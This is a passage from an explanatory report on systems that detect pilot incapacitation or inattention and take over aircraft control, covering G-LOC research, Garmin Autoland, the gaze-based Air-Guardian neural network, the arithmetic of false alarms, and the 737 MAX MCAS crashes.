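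A French team used ultrasound to test whether blood flow in a brain artery falls before a pilot's vision narrows. The results appear in AGARD's *Safety Network to Detect Performance Degradation and Pilot Incapacitation*, the proceedings of a 1990 NATO symposium. Nine volunteers made 33 centrifuge runs. In 23 runs, the flow signal fell before the volunteer's vision narrowed. In nine, the signal faded or vanished while the volunteer could still see normally. In the remaining run, the volunteer passed out although the signal had dropped only slightly. The method therefore produced false alarms and one missed loss of consciousness, and the team could not rule out that the artery or the probe had shifted under acceleration. They concluded that measuring blood flow in this artery was not enough by itself.

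Brain activity is the most direct sign of unconsciousness. An electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded through electrodes on the scalp, can confirm a loss of consciousness as it happens but gives little warning. The electrodes also pick up electrical noise from tensed muscles and helmet movement, both of which are common when a fighter pilot turns hard.

### G-LOC detection for fighters since the 1980s

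*Loss-of-Consciousness & Spatial Disorientation Auto-Recovery System* (Howard and Johnston, 1986) describes an early system that the US Air Force tested on an experimental F-16. The pilot entered a minimum altitude and armed the system, which then took over based on the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude, without monitoring the pilot's body. Auto GCAS follows the same principle.

The US Air Force also tried the harder approach of monitoring the pilot directly. It lost 14 pilots to G-LOC during the 1980s, and its medical laboratory at Wright-Patterson began work on a Loss of Consciousness Monitoring System. Albery and Van Patten told the 1990 symposium that the original plan had relied on methods such as tubes in blood vessels and electrodes on the scalp. The laboratory decided these were unworkable in air combat and looked for signs it could read without attaching anything to the pilot.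 These included blink rate, a slumping head, grip on the stick, the pulse at head level and the pilot's answer to a synthesised voice. An infrared sensor on the oxygen mask, the size of a pencil's metal tip, detected the blinks.

None of these signs was reliable enough alone, so the designers planned to check them against what the aircraft had been doing. Van Patten, in *A Methodology for the Reduction of False Alarm Rates*, proposed a boundary based on g and time, below which G-LOC was unlikely and the computer should treat a sensor reading that indicated it as suspect. The boundary was 7.2 g for exposures of up to about 27 seconds and fell for longer ones, to a little under 4 g averaged over five minutes by his formula. If the aircraft crossed the boundary below 10,000 feet, the system could give the pilot less time to respond before it took over.

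The 7.2 g boundary is too high for a pilot caught unprepared. Van Patten calculated it by adding about 4.2 g of natural tolerance, 1 g for the pressure suit and 2 g for the pilot's straining, but an unprepared pilot has only the natural tolerance. Such cases are common. In a US Navy survey, 27 percent of G-LOC episodes in flight happened to people who were fairly relaxed and had little or no protection. Van Patten therefore made the boundary conditional on proof that the suit was working and the pilot was straining. Without that proof, the check meant to remove false alarms would also suppress alarms for unprepared pilots who had lost consciousness below 7.2 g.

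In *Considerations on Aircraft Autorecovery Based on +Gz-Induced Loss of Consciousness* (1988), Whinnery, a physician at a US Navy research centre, proposed detecting G-LOC without body sensors. He had reviewed more than 500 videotaped G-LOC episodes and derived an average timetable from them. He suggested that the flight computer should run a clock based on this timetable whenever a sudden, sustained turn exceeded 3.2 g. The table compares his proposed clock with the average pilot's timetable.

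| Seconds after the g rises | Average unprotected pilot | System |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brain starts to use up its oxygen | Clock starts |
| 5 | Still conscious | Visual warning to ease the turn |
| 7 | Passes out | |
| 10 | Unconscious | Audible warning of a takeover |
| 12 | Unconscious | Takes over unless the pilot cancels |
| 15 to 19 | Unconscious, limbs may jerk | In control |
| 19 to 31 | Awake but confused | In control, or handing back |

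The clock needs no new equipment, but it cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who is coping well. The South Korean trainees who passed their test stayed conscious at 9 g for 15 seconds, yet Whinnery's clock would have taken over from each of them at 12 seconds unless they cancelled it.

A higher threshold would reduce such interruptions. In Whinnery's tally for air combat, a threshold of 3.2 g produced six visual warnings and two takeover warnings, 5 g produced four visual warnings and no takeover warnings, and 6 g produced neither. But most G-LOC episodes in the American surveys occurred between 5 and 7 g, and some at only 4 g, so a threshold high enough to avoid all these warnings would have missed many of the pilots who passed out.

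Pilots at the 1990 symposium were wary of automatic takeover. Squadron Leader Adcock, a Royal Air Force test pilot, supported a system limited to G-LOC in peacetime training, since about 10 to 12 military pilots had already died from G-LOC. He doubted that anyone could define when a conscious pilot's performance had degraded enough to justify a takeover, because good pilots fly the same task in different ways. A survey of US Navy aircrew in the same proceedings found guarded acceptance. Support was higher among senior officers and for a system the crew could switch off.

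### The hand-back problem

In Whinnery's timetable, a pilot is unconscious for 12 seconds and confused for another 12 before being fit to fly. An F-16 in the 30-degree dive calculated above would lose about 2,800 metres in those 24 seconds.

Whinnery and colleagues found that unconsciousness lasted 10.4 seconds on average, but ranged from 1 to 38 seconds, across 760 centrifuge episodes between 1978 and 1992. At least two investigators timed each episode from video, using the return of muscle tone and purposeful eye movement to mark the end of unconsciousness. These figures exclude the confusion that follows, and estimates of how long that lasts vary more. Chan and colleagues cite 56 seconds of degraded performance, compared with Whinnery's 12, probably because a pilot can look recovered long before they can fly well again.

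A system that takes control of the aircraft therefore needs a criterion for returning it to the pilot, and each one it might use has a flaw. Wang and colleagues point out that oxygen returns to the brain before normal function does, so a forehead sensor would indicate recovery too early. A fixed delay long enough for the slowest pilot to recover would keep most others from the controls for half a minute or more, perhaps with an enemy behind them.

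Whinnery considered letting the pilot cancel a takeover by moving the stick, which is the most natural signal. But in the last four seconds of unconsciousness the arms may jerk, and the computer could mistake the jerks for a command. He wanted the cancelling action to be simple enough for a pilot in combat, but a simpler action is also easier for a convulsing or confused pilot to perform by accident. Requiring a deliberate action, such as pressing a particular switch after a prompt, would exclude the jerks but would not prove that the pilot can judge altitude or read the instruments.

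How the aircraft flies while the pilot is unconscious affects how soon the pilot wakes. In the centrifuge data, people regained consciousness after 8.3 seconds on average when the g fell by at least 1 g per second, and after 13.6 seconds when it fell at less than half that rate. This favours early detection, because a system with altitude to spare can ease the turn at once, whereas Auto GCAS has to pull 5 g near the ground. The evidence is observational, because the centrifuge operators chose the rates for other purposes. Albery and Van Patten also cite work in which subjects recovered faster at about 3 g than at 1 g, so a moderate turn may help the pilot recover sooner than level flight would.

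### Error rates in recent studies

Sensors and software have improved greatly since 1990, but the published detection results remain poor. In their July 2026 review, Wang and colleagues found only a few studies that report how often a method is right.

One formula combined body mass index with the fall in brain oxygenation during centrifuge training. It identified 67.6 percent of the trainees who passed out and wrongly flagged 18.6 percent of those who did not. The formula also needs the lowest oxygen reading of the run, which may come only when the trainee is already passing out, so the reviewers consider it closer to an after-the-fact explanation than a warning.

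A second study tested early prediction of G-LOC, which an aircraft would need. Its machine-learning model combined age, height, weight, suit use, g level and brain oxygenation, using data from 124 flight students in a centrifuge. After 2.5 seconds of high g, the model was right in 64 to 65 percent of cases. It predicted between 63 and 71 percent of G-LOC cases, and more than a third of its alarms were false. Wang and colleagues judge this insufficient for any system that could trigger an automatic recovery.

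Muscle activity may give a better warning. In some centrifuge studies, electrical activity in the calf muscles dropped sharply about three seconds before G-LOC, as the pilot's straining failed. A pilot who relaxes because the turn is ending might produce a similar drop, and the researchers have not established full error rates.

All these results come from centrifuges. Pilots in flight also deal with vibration, heat and sweat while doing several things at once, so error rates there could well be higher. These rates are hard to measure, because G-LOC is rare in flight and researchers can't ethically cause it there.

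### How Garmin Autoland takes over

The problem is easier in civil aviation. Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it for an aircraft in 2020. More than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a red button, and the system can start itself if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or determines that the pilot is incapacitated. After a pressure loss, an emergency descent mode also engages. Autoland then selects a suitable airport, flies there, broadcasts its plan by radio and lands the aircraft without human help. It has authority over the whole flight, but a pilot who is able to fly can deactivate it at any point and take back the controls.

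A light aircraft in cruise can fly straight and level for minutes without danger, so Autoland has more time to detect that the pilot is impaired than a system on a fighter in a diving turn. A passenger can also judge whether the pilot is able to fly, which is hard to determine from sensors. A nuisance activation usually results in a diverted flight, but in a tight formation it could lead to the loss of two aircraft.

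### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Garmin called it the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

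On the way, the aircraft broadcast a message reporting "pilot incapacitation" and announcing a landing in 19 minutes. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). The first version of events was therefore that the pilot had been incapacitated, as Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* reported.

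The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, denied that the pilots had been incapacitated. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said that both had put on oxygen masks immediately and that the reports of incapacitation came solely from the system's automated messages. AINonline's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) also states that neither pilot was incapacitated. The company has an interest in presenting its crew as competent, but putting on masks immediately would explain why the pilots stayed well, and only the automated message in the other accounts contradicts the company's version.

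Townsley also explained why the pilots left Autoland engaged. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also could not keep some of the system's emergency functions and turn off the others. They chose to let the system fly while they monitored it, tried to communicate as far as it allowed, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

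The landing is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft safely in difficult weather, but it does not show that the system can recognise an incapacitated pilot, because no pilot on board was incapacitated. The pressure trigger worked correctly, but the system then broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, which a loss of cabin pressure alone does not establish. A message reporting only the loss of pressure and the automatic landing would have been accurate whatever the crew's condition.

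### Tempest and other new combat aircraft

The boldest claims about pilot monitoring concern Tempest, a fighter that does not yet exist. Britain is developing it with Italy and Japan for service from 2035. The BBC's *A mind-reading combat jet for the future* reported plans for helmet sensors that would monitor brain signals and other medical data. Software would build a profile of each pilot over many flights, and could take over if the pilot lost consciousness under high g. A personal baseline would address a weakness in the centrifuge studies, since the same reading can be harmless in one pilot and dangerous in another.

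In October 2020, BAE Systems test pilots were trying eye-tracking and related technologies in a Typhoon fighter under controlled conditions to learn more about workload, stress and fatigue, according to Engineering News' *Major UK groups highlight advanced technologies they are developing for future fighter*. A "virtual co-pilot" that might take over some of the pilot's tasks was still a concept. In *The Pilot making the most out of the cockpit*, BAE Systems describes measuring workload through skin response, heart rate, breathing, eye movements and EEG. Neither account reports a test in which such measurements caused an aircraft to take control.

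In a statement on eye-tracking, BAE Systems also said that the software should not always ask permission before it helps with a task, because constant requests would soon annoy the pilot. But the pilot must always be able to see which task the software is performing. This rule works for sharing tasks with an alert pilot but does not help one who has passed out.

American equipment has had more testing in flight. The Integrated Cockpit Sensing system, which the Air Force Research Laboratory is developing with BAE Systems, monitors the pilot, the cabin air and the life-support equipment. *AFRL-developed physiological monitoring system undergoes flight tests* (Wetsig, 2024) reports F-16 flights in Nevada in January and February 2024 and in California that March, where six test pilot school students used the system to collect data. BAE Systems' *Integrated Cockpit Sensing* describes it as a way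 to understand and prevent unexplained physiological episodes. Neither account mentions a connection to the flight controls. The data could still show how healthy pilots' signals behave in real flying and how often a detector would mistake them for those of a pilot in trouble, which the centrifuge studies do not show.

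## Detecting that a pilot has lost concentration

A pilot who has lost concentration is harder to detect than one who has passed out, because the pilot's eyes are open and their hands may still be moving the controls. No sensor measures attention directly. The closest thing a cockpit can record is where the pilot is looking, so researchers have tried to use gaze as a trigger.

One such design, Air-Guardian, comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that runs alongside the pilot and takes control when the pilot's gaze is too far from the part of the scene that most influences the network. The US Air Force, the Office of Naval Research and Boeing supported the work. MIT News presented it as a way to catch risks early, whereas a traditional autopilot intervenes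 only when the aircraft breaches a safety limit. Auto GCAS intervenes only in the last seconds before a crash would occur, so a reliable earlier trigger would be valuable.

### How Air-Guardian compares gaze with a saliency map

An eye tracker typically shines infrared light at the eyes and films the reflections on the cornea. It works out the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil relative to these reflections. In *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026) used tracking glasses accurate to 0.6 degrees, or about a centimetre on a display one metre away.

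Air-Guardian cannot use eye tracking on its neural network, so it uses a saliency map, an image that marks how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. The network learned to turn images of the scene into flight commands by imitating expert flights. An algorithm called VisualBackProp makes the map by following every path from a pixel through the network to the output. It multiplies the activations (signal strengths) along each path, adds up the products and multiplies the sum by the pixel's value. For example, if a pixel with a value of 1 has two paths, one with activations of 0.5 and 0.8 and the other with 0.2 and 0.1, its saliency is 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42, apart from a constant factor.

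The software then reduces each side's attention to one point, the weighted centre:

dc = Σ wx / Σ w

Here x is a pixel's position and w is its weight in the map. The guardian intervenes if the distance between the pilot's centre and the network's exceeds a threshold, df.

This simplification can mislead. Suppose the network's map has a weight of 3 at position 100 and a weight of 1 at position 300. Its centre is (3 × 100 + 1 × 300) ÷ 4 = 150. With a threshold of 60, a pilot looking at position 100 keeps control, but a pilot looking at position 300 loses it, although the network also uses that part of the image. Yin and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing a type of network whose maps tend to highlight the next goal, but acknowledge that other networks would need a more elaborate comparison.

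The comparison sets a switch, I, to 1 when the guardian should intervene and to 0 when the pilot should fly. (The formula for this switch has its inequality the wrong way round, presumably a misprint, because it contradicts the explanation in the text.) A second formula chooses the commands u that go to the aircraft over the next few time steps, given the pilot's commands uR and the guardian's commands uG:

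min Σ ( ‖u − uR‖Qh + I · ‖u − uG‖QG )

The first term, weighted by Qh, penalises any departure from the pilot's commands, and the second, weighted by QG, penalises any departure from the guardian's. The chosen commands must also keep the aircraft within a safe set of states, according to a model of how it moves.

When I is 0, the second term disappears and the aircraft follows the pilot, as long as that is safe. When I is 1, the weights determine how much the pilot's and the guardian's commands each count. Yin and colleagues call the calculation a quadratic program, which implies that the penalties are squared and the result is a weighted average of the two commands. If the pilot commands level wings, the guardian commands a 20-degree bank, and the guardian's weight is three times the pilot's, the aircraft banks 15 degrees.

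In the simulator tests, however, the guardian had full control whenever it was active, and the pilot had full control otherwise. Under the same rule, the pilot regains control once the two centres are close enough again. The rule sets no minimum time, so a glance away could start a takeover, and a glance back could end one before the pilot had understood the situation.

Yin and colleagues admit that the safe set cannot fully guarantee safety if the guardian does not check the pilot's commands while the two attention maps agree. To include limits such as the distance to an obstacle, they would need another network to estimate those values from the camera image, which they leave for future work.

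The paper also includes a mathematical proof that the aircraft stays safe, but the proof assumes that the guardian's own commands are safe. The proof also treats an attention map as a measure of how commands change when the image changes. This fairly describes a saliency map but not human gaze, because a pilot can look straight at a cliff and still steer into it.

### The simulator and drone tests

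In the simulator, six people with no training for the task used a joystick to fly a fixed-wing aircraft through a low canyon and collect stars at waypoints. Yin and colleagues explain that their network, which had learned from two hours of expert flying, was no better than a professional pilot. Each person flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without it. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46 to 23 percent, and the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Each star was worth 0.5 points, so even the assisted pilots averaged less than one star per flight.

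In the second experiment, six people flew a real quadrotor drone towards a red camping chair, each making eight flights with the guardian and eight without. The guardian's network had learned from about 100 expert flights in the woods in different seasons. The main test represented the pilot's attention with the saliency map of a second network, trained to imitate one human pilot. Additional outdoor tests used an eye tracker. With the guardian on, the drone's average top speed dropped from 1.56 to 1.10, and its average greatest distance from the direct route from 1.03 to 0.86. The speed result is statistically strong, but the distance result is borderline.

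These results show that the guardian helped beginners, but not that gaze was the reason. Yin and colleagues report no flights by the guardian alone. If the network flies better than an untrained person, it would prevent some collisions even if it took over at random. A stronger test would compare the gaze trigger with random takeovers of the same total length. The researchers also had no separate measure of distraction, so they could not check whether people had stopped concentrating when the guardian took over.

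The tests are even weaker evidence about combat. Nobody fired at the aircraft, there was no high acceleration, and the pilot had no radar display or wingman to watch. The network learned where a pilot should look from a task with an obvious goal, but a fighter pilot often has several reasons to look in different directions. The drone's lower speed also can't be assumed to make a fighter safer, because a fighter that slows down near an enemy may be in more danger.

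### Whether a mismatch in gaze means impairment

A pilot may have good reasons to look away from the point the network selects. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* cites a review of 50 aviation studies in which experts scanned more efficiently than novices and made better use of peripheral vision. An eye tracker records only where the eyes point, so it misses what an expert notices at the edge of vision. The right place to look also depends on the task. Li, Yu and Braithwaite found that military pilots in a flight simulator used different scan patterns for different types of target. A network trained on one kind of mission could classify a competent pilot on another as distracted.

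A narrow gaze does not prove that attention has failed. In *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing*, 18 pilots with little flying experience looked at the runway for longer and shifted their gaze in simpler patterns when the landing was harder. Some of that narrowing may be a sensible response to the difficulty.

The opposite error, missing an impaired pilot, is more dangerous. It can happen because an impaired pilot may look where a healthy one should. *Quantifying the Impact of Spatial Disorientation on Pilot Mental Workload* (Evertsen, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 14 Dutch military helicopter pilots in a moving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The pilots flew or monitored scenarios with and without disorienting effects, such as a sloping cloud layer that looked like the horizon, while solving spoken arithmetic problems. Their reaction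 times rose by 15.4 percent during the disorienting effects, compared with 7.1 percent in the matching normal scenarios. They also spent more time looking at the display with the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows which way is up. Disoriented pilots should do this, so a system that checks for a wandering gaze would not have detected a problem.

In one scenario, the pilots flew over a smooth sea without visible texture. Only 23 percent reported anything unusual the first time, yet the pilots as a group answered more slowly and looked more at the attitude indicator. A detector that looks for the right gaze pattern may therefore reveal some disorientation that pilots do not notice. Evertsen and colleagues could not determine gaze direction in 6.8 percent of the eye-tracking samples because of blinks or measurement errors, so a takeover system would need a rule for such gaps.

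Listening to something can instead make pilots look outside more. *Pilots gaze more outside while performing an auditory cognitive task* (Landman, Stuldreher and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 novice military pilots with 13 experienced military helicopter pilots in two simulators. With an added listening task, novices spent 1.2 times as much time looking outside, and experienced pilots 1.5 times as much. The novices held altitude less well, but the experienced pilots controlled their bank angle better. Looking outside more therefore did not consistently accompany worse flying on these measures. A trigger based on time spent looking outside would have been more likely to take control from the experienced pilots, whose gaze shifted more.

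Gaze can also stay the same when the mind is overloaded. Hamann and colleagues put 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator and had them enter headings they had heard up to three commands earlier while holding a set altitude. At the hardest level, the pilots' accuracy was 27 percentage points lower than at the easiest, and they rated their workload as high. Brain activity, brain oxygenation and heart rate changed with difficulty, but none of the eye-tracking measures did. The researchers suggest that the task dictated where the pilots looked. Two pilots' eye-tracking files were unusable, and a sample this small could miss a modest effect, but the experiment shows that gaze direction may reveal little about what someone is thinking.

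Other evidence favours eye measures. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes pupil size, blinks and the length of fixations as reliable signs of workload. But pupils also widen with general arousal, which is normal in combat. In *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, an algorithm chose the nine most useful signals for estimating pilots' workload, and only one came from gaze tracking. It was the share of time spent looking outside the cockpit, which fits the results of Landman and colleagues.

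Gaze may also reflect trust. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) cite work in which eye movements helped to show how far people trusted an automated system. A pilot who ignores a display may therefore be relying on the automation behind it. In Scielzo and Lin's own experiment, with 28 participants in an F-16 simulator, the metal cockpit shell caused heavy data loss from wireless wrist sensors, and only the pulse signal was good enough to use.

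Eye trackers can operate in military aircraft. Babu, JeevithaShree and colleagues used them on four test flights in Hawk and Jaguar jets (*Estimating Pilots’ Cognitive Load From Ocular Parameters Through Simulation and In-Flight Studies*, 2019). But estimating a pilot's workload in flight is much easier than proving that the pilot is unfit to fly.

### Ten wrong takeovers for each right one

Even when a detector is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a pilot is impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of flight, and a detector catches 99 percent of the impaired minutes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the normal ones. About 10 of every 11 alarms would be false.

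In a million minutes of flying there are 1,000 impaired minutes, of which the detector catches 990. There are also 999,000 normal minutes, and it wrongly flags 9,990 of them. Only 990 of its 10,980 alarms are true, or about 9 percent. If every alarm causes a takeover, the machine wrongly overrides the pilot ten times for each time it is right. The general formula is:

share of true alarms = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

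Here p is the share of minutes in which the pilot is impaired, s is the share of those minutes that the detector catches, and f is the share of normal minutes that it wrongly flags.

At this rate, the aircraft would take control from the pilot without justification about every 100 minutes, and few squadrons would leave such a system switched on. Catching the last 1 percent of impaired minutes would hardly help. For even half the alarms to be true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about one in 1,000 normal minutes.

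The example uses favorable assumptions. The brain-oxygen formula from centrifuge training has much higher error rates and would produce about 275 false alarms for each true one at the same rate of impairment. Serious impairment may also be rarer than one minute in 1,000. If it occurred in one minute in 100,000, even the 99 percent detector would give about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

Laboratory studies can hide this problem because they often make impairment common. If half the minutes in an experiment are impaired, 99 percent of the same detector's alarms are correct, because there are fewer healthy minutes in which it can raise a false alarm.

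### Requiring a dangerous flight path as well

Engineers can cut false alarms by requiring a second sign, such as a dangerous flight path, before the machine takes over. Suppose the flight path looks dangerous in 1 percent of normal minutes and in only half of impaired ones, since an inattentive pilot may still be flying straight and level. The table shows the results over a million minutes if the machine requires both signs or only one.

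| What triggers a takeover | Impaired minutes caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze alone | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Gaze and flight path, independent | 495 | 100 | 83% |
| Gaze and flight path, often wrong together | 495 | 2,997 | 14% |
| Either gaze or flight path, independent | 995 | 19,880 | 5% |

If the two signs are independent, requiring both reduces wrong takeovers from one in about 100 minutes to one in about 10,000, but the machine misses half of the impaired minutes. Many of the missed minutes are not immediately dangerous, and the machine can still act later if the aircraft begins to dive. Letting either sign trigger a takeover catches almost every impaired minute but doubles the false alarms compared with using one sign.

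Independence here means that, among healthy pilots, a strange gaze makes a dangerous-looking flight path no more likely, and that the same is true among impaired pilots. This is doubtful in a fighter, because some manoeuvres can produce both signs in a fully alert pilot. A pilot attacking a ground target dives towards the ground while looking at the target, and a pilot in a dogfight may turn hard while looking back over one shoulder at an opponent. The third row of the table shows the result if the flight path looks dangerous in 30 percent, rather than 1 percent, of the normal minutes with a false gaze alarm. Most of the benefit then disappears, and the machine is again wrong about six times for each time it is right.

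Faults can also make the two signs appear together. High acceleration may shift a helmet-mounted eye tracker during the same turn that makes the flight path look dangerous. If both detectors use the same camera or navigation system, a single failure could set off both. Requiring the gaze alarm to last longer would filter out brief glances, but not errors with a lasting cause, such as terrain unlike anything in the network's training data.

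The signs can also fail together in an impaired pilot. A pilot fixated on a target may fly into the ground while looking straight at the target. If the network's saliency map also peaks there, the gaze detector will miss the impairment. A system that requires both signs before it acts would then do nothing in one of the cases where it is most needed, so a gaze trigger should not be able to block Auto GCAS.

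Engineers have already flown other software that detects danger from the aircraft's state and needs no information about the pilot's attention. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test autonomous flight. The software uses control barrier functions, which give the aircraft a safety margin and limit how fast any command may reduce it. That limit approaches zero as the margin does. The software controls how hard the aircraft pulls and how fast it rolls. It succeeded at all 14 test points, including attempts by the pilot to break the limits.

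A shrinking margin of this kind could serve as the second sign, well before a crash is imminent. Requiring a truly dangerous flight path would lose most of the early warning that gaze provides. As a compromise, the gaze alarm could change the timing of a takeover but not start one. When the alarm is on, for instance, Auto GCAS could act three seconds before the last possible moment instead of 1.5. In the 30-degree dive worked out earlier, the recovery would then start about 173 metres higher. A false gaze alarm would matter only when the aircraft was already heading for the ground, but that is also when an attacking pilot would most resent an early pull-up.

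### Redirecting attention instead of taking control

A gaze detector can guide an operator's attention instead of triggering a takeover. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) used real-time eye tracking to show military mission commanders where to direct their attention in a simulated drone command centre, and the commanders performed better. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a related idea in the air. During live combat manoeuvres, participants worked on other combat tasks while simulated autonomous software appeared to fly the aircraft. A system that helped them divide their attention improved their performance, raised their trust and lowered their workload.

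A French, Canadian and American team developed a simulator called STAR-SKY to study how pilots and AI should share control. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* that the AI may bypass the pilot and take direct control when time is short. In the trial they report, however, the AI only recommended a takeover, which the pilot could refuse. Average performance on simulated strike missions was 64 percent without help, 81 percent with an autopilot that the pilot switched on, and 89 percent with the AI's recommendations. The paper does not give the number of participants. If participants flew the three conditions in that order, practice may explain part of the improvement.

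A false cue is less serious than a false takeover because it usually takes only a glance from the pilot, not control of the aircraft. Ten false cues for each useful one might therefore be tolerable, although pilots switched off the old ground warnings because they sounded too often.

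## The 737 MAX: an override that acted on a false reading

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots tried to raise them. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Like Auto GCAS, the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), monitored the aircraft rather than the pilots. But Auto GCAS is designed to put doing no harm ahead of preventing a crash, whereas MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor without checking them, and those readings were wrong in both crashes.

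### How MCAS moved the tail

The 737 MAX's engines are bigger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changes how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing said it installed MCAS so that the aircraft "feels and flies like other 737s", according to The Independent. Albright (2019), in a case study written for pilots, adds that the software spared Boeing a new type certification and extra pilot training. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) treats MCAS as a handling aid, part of an older system that adjusts the tail as speed changes, though others often describe it as anti-stall software.

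MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A small vane on each side of the nose measures this angle. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the vane in use showed a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged flap along the back of the stabiliser. So that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing, they can also tilt the stabiliser itself, which is called trimming, with thumb switches on the control wheel. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough nose-down, even a pilot pulling as hard as possible cannot hold the nose up.

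The stabiliser's scale runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to 17. On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS command moved it from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount whatever its starting position, so its commands could add up. A second full command, with no correction in between, would have moved it to fully nose-down.

The pilots could interrupt a command with their thumb switches, but releasing the switches reset the software. If the vane still showed a high angle, MCAS gave a new command five seconds later, as the FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

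Pulling back on the column, the most natural way to resist the dive, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling against a runaway stabiliser cut off its electric motor. Boeing had to bypass this protection for MCAS because the software was meant to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up, for example in a steep turn.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The Lion Air aircraft that left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on its left side. A workshop had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair, and it read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators could not determine whether mechanics had tested it properly after fitting it.

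The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and completed the flight, but their defect report was incomplete and mechanics did not fix the problem, according to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*.

The next crew did not use the cutout switches. The captain used his thumb switches more than 20 times to trim the nose back up after MCAS pushed it down. He then gave the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each new command. The ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

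The captain's repeated corrections show that he could still tell which way the nose should go. He was fit to fly the aircraft, but he did not know what was moving the tail.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

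Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right vane never showed more than 15.3. The captain's column began to shake, warning of a stall, and kept shaking until near the end of the flight. The false angle also corrupted the speed and altitude on his display. The autopilot engaged on his third attempt, but it was also using the false data and lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need. It disconnected after 32 seconds.

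MCAS gave its first command four seconds later, once the flaps were up. By the end of that command, the captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units of trim. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS commanded nose-down trim again. This time he cut the command short by trimming up for nine seconds.

The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, then correctly suggested using the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the captain agreed. When MCAS gave a third command, the stabiliser did not move.

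But the switches had also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left the stabiliser at 2.3 units. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and dropped when only one did. The first officer tried to trim by hand with a wheel in the cockpit and reported that it was not working. Air pressure on a badly trimmed stabiliser makes this wheel hard to turn, and the pressure grows with speed. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft was now flying faster than its 340-knot limit.

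The crew then apparently switched the electric motor back on. The cockpit recorder picked up a click, and the flight recorder registered two brief trim-up commands. Five seconds after the second, MCAS gave its fourth and last command, which moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. Within seconds the aircraft was descending at more than 5,000 feet a minute. When the recordings stopped, 23 seconds after the last MCAS command, the aircraft was pointing more than 40 degrees below the horizon and travelling at about 500 knots.

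Ethiopia's investigators named repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board contests their report, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The crew's handling also mattered. Reducing power would have lowered the force on the trim wheel, and using the electric trim for longer before switching it off would have left them less force to hold against. But the false reading had also disrupted the automatic throttle, without an explicit alert. The crew found the right switches less than 40 seconds after the first MCAS command, which counts against the idea that they were simply incompetent.

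### The faults that combined

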